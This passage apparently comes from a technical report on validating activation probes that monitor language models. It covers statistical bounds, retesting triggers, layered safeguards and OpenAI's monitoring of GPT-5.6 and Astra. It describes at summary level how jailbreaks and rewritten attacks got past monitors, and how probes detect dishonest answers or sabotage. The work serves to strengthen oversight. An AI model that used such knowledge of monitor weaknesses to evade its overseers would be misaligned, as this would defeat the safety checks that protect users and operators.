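Tests of general ability should cover more than knowledge and mathematics, because Siu and colleagues found the largest side effects in social behaviour and in moral and political judgement. The tests also need enough questions. A score of 60% on 500 questions is uncertain by about 4 points either way, so a test can show "no significant loss" when the model has lost several points. Evaluators would do better to set a maximum acceptable loss, such as 2 points, and require evidence that the actual loss is smaller.

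If the vector acts only when a detector fires, the detector has to pass its own tests first.

### Why more prompts can't replace more models

Running ten thousand prompts through one model is easy, and it makes a result look well supported. But the extra prompts only show more precisely how well the signal works on that model. If researchers test $M$ models with $N$ prompts each, the standard error of the average recall is

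$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{MN}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{model}}$ measures how much recall differs between models and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ how much results differ between prompts. More prompts shrink only the second term. If recall differs between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, testing four models leaves a standard error of at least 5 points, whether each model processes a hundred prompts or a million.

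For the claim that a method works on unseen models, each model therefore supplies one observation: the method stayed within its limits there, or it didn't. Suppose the method fails on a share $p$ of all models, and researchers test $n$ models drawn at random. The chance that it succeeds on all of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

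$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a method passes on all four models tested, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 53%, because the fourth root of 0.05 is 0.47. A method that fails on half of all models would still pass four in a row one time in sixteen.

| Models tested, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
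| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Song and colleagues tested AISA on 12 models. Even if all 12 count as successes, AISA could still fail on up to 22% of models (the 95% upper confidence limit). Testing 20 models would lower that limit to 14% if none failed, but a single failure would bring it back to 22%.

Even these limits are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the models are independent. Models from one family share an architecture and much of their training data, so a method that works on one will probably work on the others. Three of Tsatsos's four base models come from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama-3.1. DeepSeek also made all four distilled versions with the same recipe, a limitation that Tsatsos acknowledges. If the three Qwen models nearly always succeed or fail together, the study has about two independent observations, and the limit rises from 53% to 78%.

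A standard correction for grouped data gives a rough idea of the cost. With $m$ models per family and a correlation of $\rho$ between results in the same family, $n$ models are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twenty models in four families of five, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth 6.7 models. The limit is then about 36%, not 14%.

Researchers tend to pick open models that fit on their hardware and that earlier papers used, while an operator's next model may be newer, larger or built differently. No formula corrects for that choice of models. Bakker and Louizos's carried probes did much worse on BeaverTails with Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-20B than with the six models used in development.

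The bound matters most to a vendor who sells a probe for models the vendor has never seen. An operator who runs one model can test that model, so they don't need a claim about models in general.

### Holding out whole model families

A fair test of a general claim keeps entire families out of development:

1. **Group the models by origin.** Models with the same base belong together, so DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models go with the other Qwen models. Models with the same distillation teacher should also stay on one side of the split.
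2. **Develop the method on some of the groups.** This is the time to compare layers, token positions, types of probe and ways of setting the threshold.
3. **Fix the choices in writing.** The record should include the definition of failure and the list of models to test.
4. **Run the test once on the remaining groups.** Every failure counts, including models on which the method won't run.

A recipe may still include choices made on the new model, such as picking the layer with the best validation score. But the rule for making them has to be fixed in advance, and it can't use labels from the final test.

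Choosing afterwards can make a method look much better than it is, as Natarajan and colleagues' results for deception instructions showed.

Duan's study shows the value of fixing criteria early. Before the full run, Duan defined a big drop as a fall of at least 0.05 in AUC and an unusable probe as one with an AUC below 0.70, and excluded probes that started below 0.75. Duan later varied the cut-off for a big drop from 0.03 to 0.07. At every cut-off, fewer than 7% of quantisation cells had big drops, compared with more than 35% for every type of fine-tuning.

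Duan required the system that predicts which probes will fail to beat the best lookup rule by at least 0.05 in rank correlation. The system met that margin in every test except the one on a new model. If Duan hadn't set the margin beforehand, readers could easily have mistaken the small gain in that test for success on unseen models.

### When to test again

Duan recommends revalidating monitors by default after any event that adapts the weights. Duan also recommends light spot checks after quantisation, rather than exempting it, because up to 3.3% of cells had a big drop. The table adds changes to the inputs and the software, which Duan didn't study as triggers for revalidation.

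| Event | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, distillation, a new adapter or a new base model | Full revalidation | Probes often lost accuracy after fine-tuning |
| Further training of a quantised model | Full revalidation | This did the most damage in Duan's tests |
| A new chat template, system prompt or tool format | Full revalidation | Probes respond to format and token position |
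| Longer contexts | Revalidation on long prompts | A mean-pooled probe missed 99% of long attacks |
| A new user population, language or product | Revalidation on the new traffic | False alarms rose from 5% to as much as 27% on real users' prompts |
| Quantisation alone | Spot check | Big drops were rare, and no probe became unusable |
| Merging an adapter that has already passed | Spot check | Merged and separate adapters gave almost identical results |
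| A new batch size, GPU or software version | Spot check | Rounding changed few verdicts when the text stayed the same |

When only the inputs change, the operator needs to test only the new kinds of prompt, because results on the old kinds still hold. After a change to the weights, the operator needs to retest every kind of prompt.

A spot check can be small because it compares two versions on the same prompts. The operator runs a few hundred prompts through both and counts how many verdicts change in each direction. If none of 299 verdicts changes, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar prompts whose verdict would change is 1%. If more verdicts change than the operator decided beforehand to allow, the operator should do a full revalidation.

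User populations also change without notice. A steady rise or fall in the share of flagged traffic is an easy-to-monitor sign that the inputs have changed, and it should prompt a test even if nobody has changed the system.

### How much evidence each use needs

The least demanding use of the probe is to rank cases for human review when there are too many to read. This needs no threshold, so the operator mainly has to show that the top of the list contains more real harm than a random sample or the cases a word filter flags. Reviewers should still read some cases at random, because otherwise nobody will notice a kind of harm that the probe always ranks low.

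When a probe is one of several safeguards, both its threshold and its place in the system matter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that check every token a model generates during internal training and testing. They pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computation and examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the investigators find signs of a serious security violation, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors.

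Cunningham and colleagues point out that a first stage like this escalates exchanges instead of refusing them, so its misses matter more than its false alarms. Validation should therefore measure its recall on every important kind of attack and also test the whole system.

The whole system needs to be tested because safeguards often miss the same cases. Two detectors that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but the errors rarely are. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the recall of the company's monitoring system on hard test cases.

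| Domain | Prompts | Replies | Overall | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

The last column is calculated from the first two, assuming that "overall" counts a conversation caught at either point, which fits the figures. In cybersecurity, checking the prompts added less than a percentage point to what checking the replies already caught. This overlap isn't surprising, since both checks belong to the same system, but multiplying their miss rates would have greatly overstated how much they catch together.

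A probe that serves as the only safeguard needs much stronger evidence. It has to pass every relevant test on the exact model in use, show a low miss rate on a large set of attacks, and withstand attackers who adapt to it, which a fixed test set can't measure.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.6's full set of safeguards before release. In every round, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. These are attacks that work across many prohibited requests. The testers had more information than real attackers would, including the monitor's written reasoning and live feedback on its verdicts. OpenAI worked to fix the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

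A single probe would be easier to defeat than that layered system. Google DeepMind's selected probe missed many attacks rewritten to hide their purpose, even though no attacker had adapted to the probe. On this evidence, operators should not rely on a probe alone to prevent severe harm.

### Too few harmful examples

The main objection to this testing is that the most serious harms are rare, so labelled examples are scarce. An operator who wants to detect a model sabotaging its work may have three confirmed cases or none. Revalidation also takes time, and companies update their models often.

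Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, fitted probes to detect spam emails with Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, using as few as one to ten positive examples.

The main idea of one study is to use all the available negative examples instead of discarding most of them to balance the classes. It combined the few positives with 1,750 ordinary emails for spam or 340 honest answers for dishonesty. Compared with balanced training, this raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, and raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 9 and 3 points, respectively. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUC gains almost disappeared.

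GPT-4o-mini wrote extra spam emails based on the real ones. Using these to double the number of positives helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the number of positives ten or twenty times made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the style of the generated text.

The gains did not clearly carry over to new data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the email probes to spam text messages, using all the negatives raised AUC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3 points. They also removed examples that the language model misjudged, which made both tasks easier. They warn that success on spam doesn't guarantee success on new and complex kinds of misalignment.

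Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, recommend another way to save labels, which is to combine a probe with a prompt written for the task. They favour this when the operator can spare the extra computation, because it also generalises well.

These methods reduce the number of examples needed to fit a probe, but not the number needed to show that it rarely misses positive cases. Tyagi and Heimersheim could test their probes on held-out sets in which half the examples were positive because their datasets contain plenty of spam and dishonest answers, but an operator with ten real cases has no such test set.

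The formula for models also applies to harmful examples. If a probe catches all of $n$ new examples, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. With three examples the limit is 63%, and with ten it is 26%. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 examples with no misses, and below 1% takes 299. The builder can't have used any of these examples to fit the probe or choose its settings, and they have to resemble the attacks the system will face.

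Searching live traffic won't turn up many of the harmful requests a probe misses. If 100 requests in a million are harmful and the probe catches 80, the traffic it passes contains 20 harmful requests per million. A reviewer who checked 10,000 of the passed requests at random would find, on average, 0.2 harmful ones.

To test a safeguard against harmful user requests, experts can write attacks or collect them from investigations. OpenAI combines difficult cases from real traffic, conversations found by its investigators and synthetic examples, and has experts check them. To test a safeguard against misconduct by the model itself, the operator may have to depend on staged scenarios. A low miss rate on staged cases is useful evidence, but only for real cases that resemble them.

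False alarms are much easier to measure than misses because harmless examples are plentiful. If a probe flags none of 2,995 harmless prompts, its false-alarm rate on similar prompts is probably below 0.1%. An operator may therefore have a good estimate of the false-alarm rate while knowing almost nothing about the miss rate. That is enough to justify using the probe to rank cases or as an extra check, but not to justify removing another safeguard.

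The delay is a smaller problem than the shortage of examples. Running an existing set of labelled prompts through a changed model usually takes little computation compared with training that model. Only labels that describe the model's own behaviour have to be collected again. If time is short, the operator can use failure prediction to choose which probes to test first, though Duan calls this "triage, not certification". If a release can't wait, the operator can let the untested probe escalate cases but not clear them, and have a text-based guard check everything until the results arrive.

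### What OpenAI reports about retesting

In July 2026, OpenAI added activation classifiers to the safeguards for Sol and Terra, two of the three GPT-5.6 models. If a classifier detects signs of harmful content while the model is writing, the system pauses the reply and a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI uses the same method for each model but trains and tunes the classifiers separately because activation patterns differ between models.

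The published results don't show how well the classifiers themselves work. The recall figures cover the whole monitoring system, and the section on monitor performance gives no false-positive rate. OpenAI also says it keeps changing its models after launch, but in its account of the safeguards it doesn't say whether it retests the classifiers after each change.

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra repeated the statement about separate training and again gave only end-to-end performance. It also repeated, word for word, the July comparison between the current reasoning monitor and the one for GPT-5.5, so it is unclear whether OpenAI reran the comparison.

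OpenAI retested the complete system against known jailbreaks and found no material regressions. But new searches found further jailbreaks that got the system to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. So retesting old attacks after an update is necessary, but it can't replace looking for new ones.

In an outside test of Astra, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, measured both failures to refuse and unnecessary refusals. The protected model refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. These figures combine the model's own refusals with the effect of the external safeguards, so they don't show how much the activation classifiers contributed.

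OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. It gave no estimate of how often this would happen.

Retesting is a harder problem for classifiers that monitor training runs. During reinforcement learning, the weights change throughout the run, so a probe fitted at the start may be applied to a noticeably different model by the end. OpenAI requires this monitoring for models at least as capable as Sol when their training involves tools, but its account doesn't mention how often it refits or retests the classifiers during a run.
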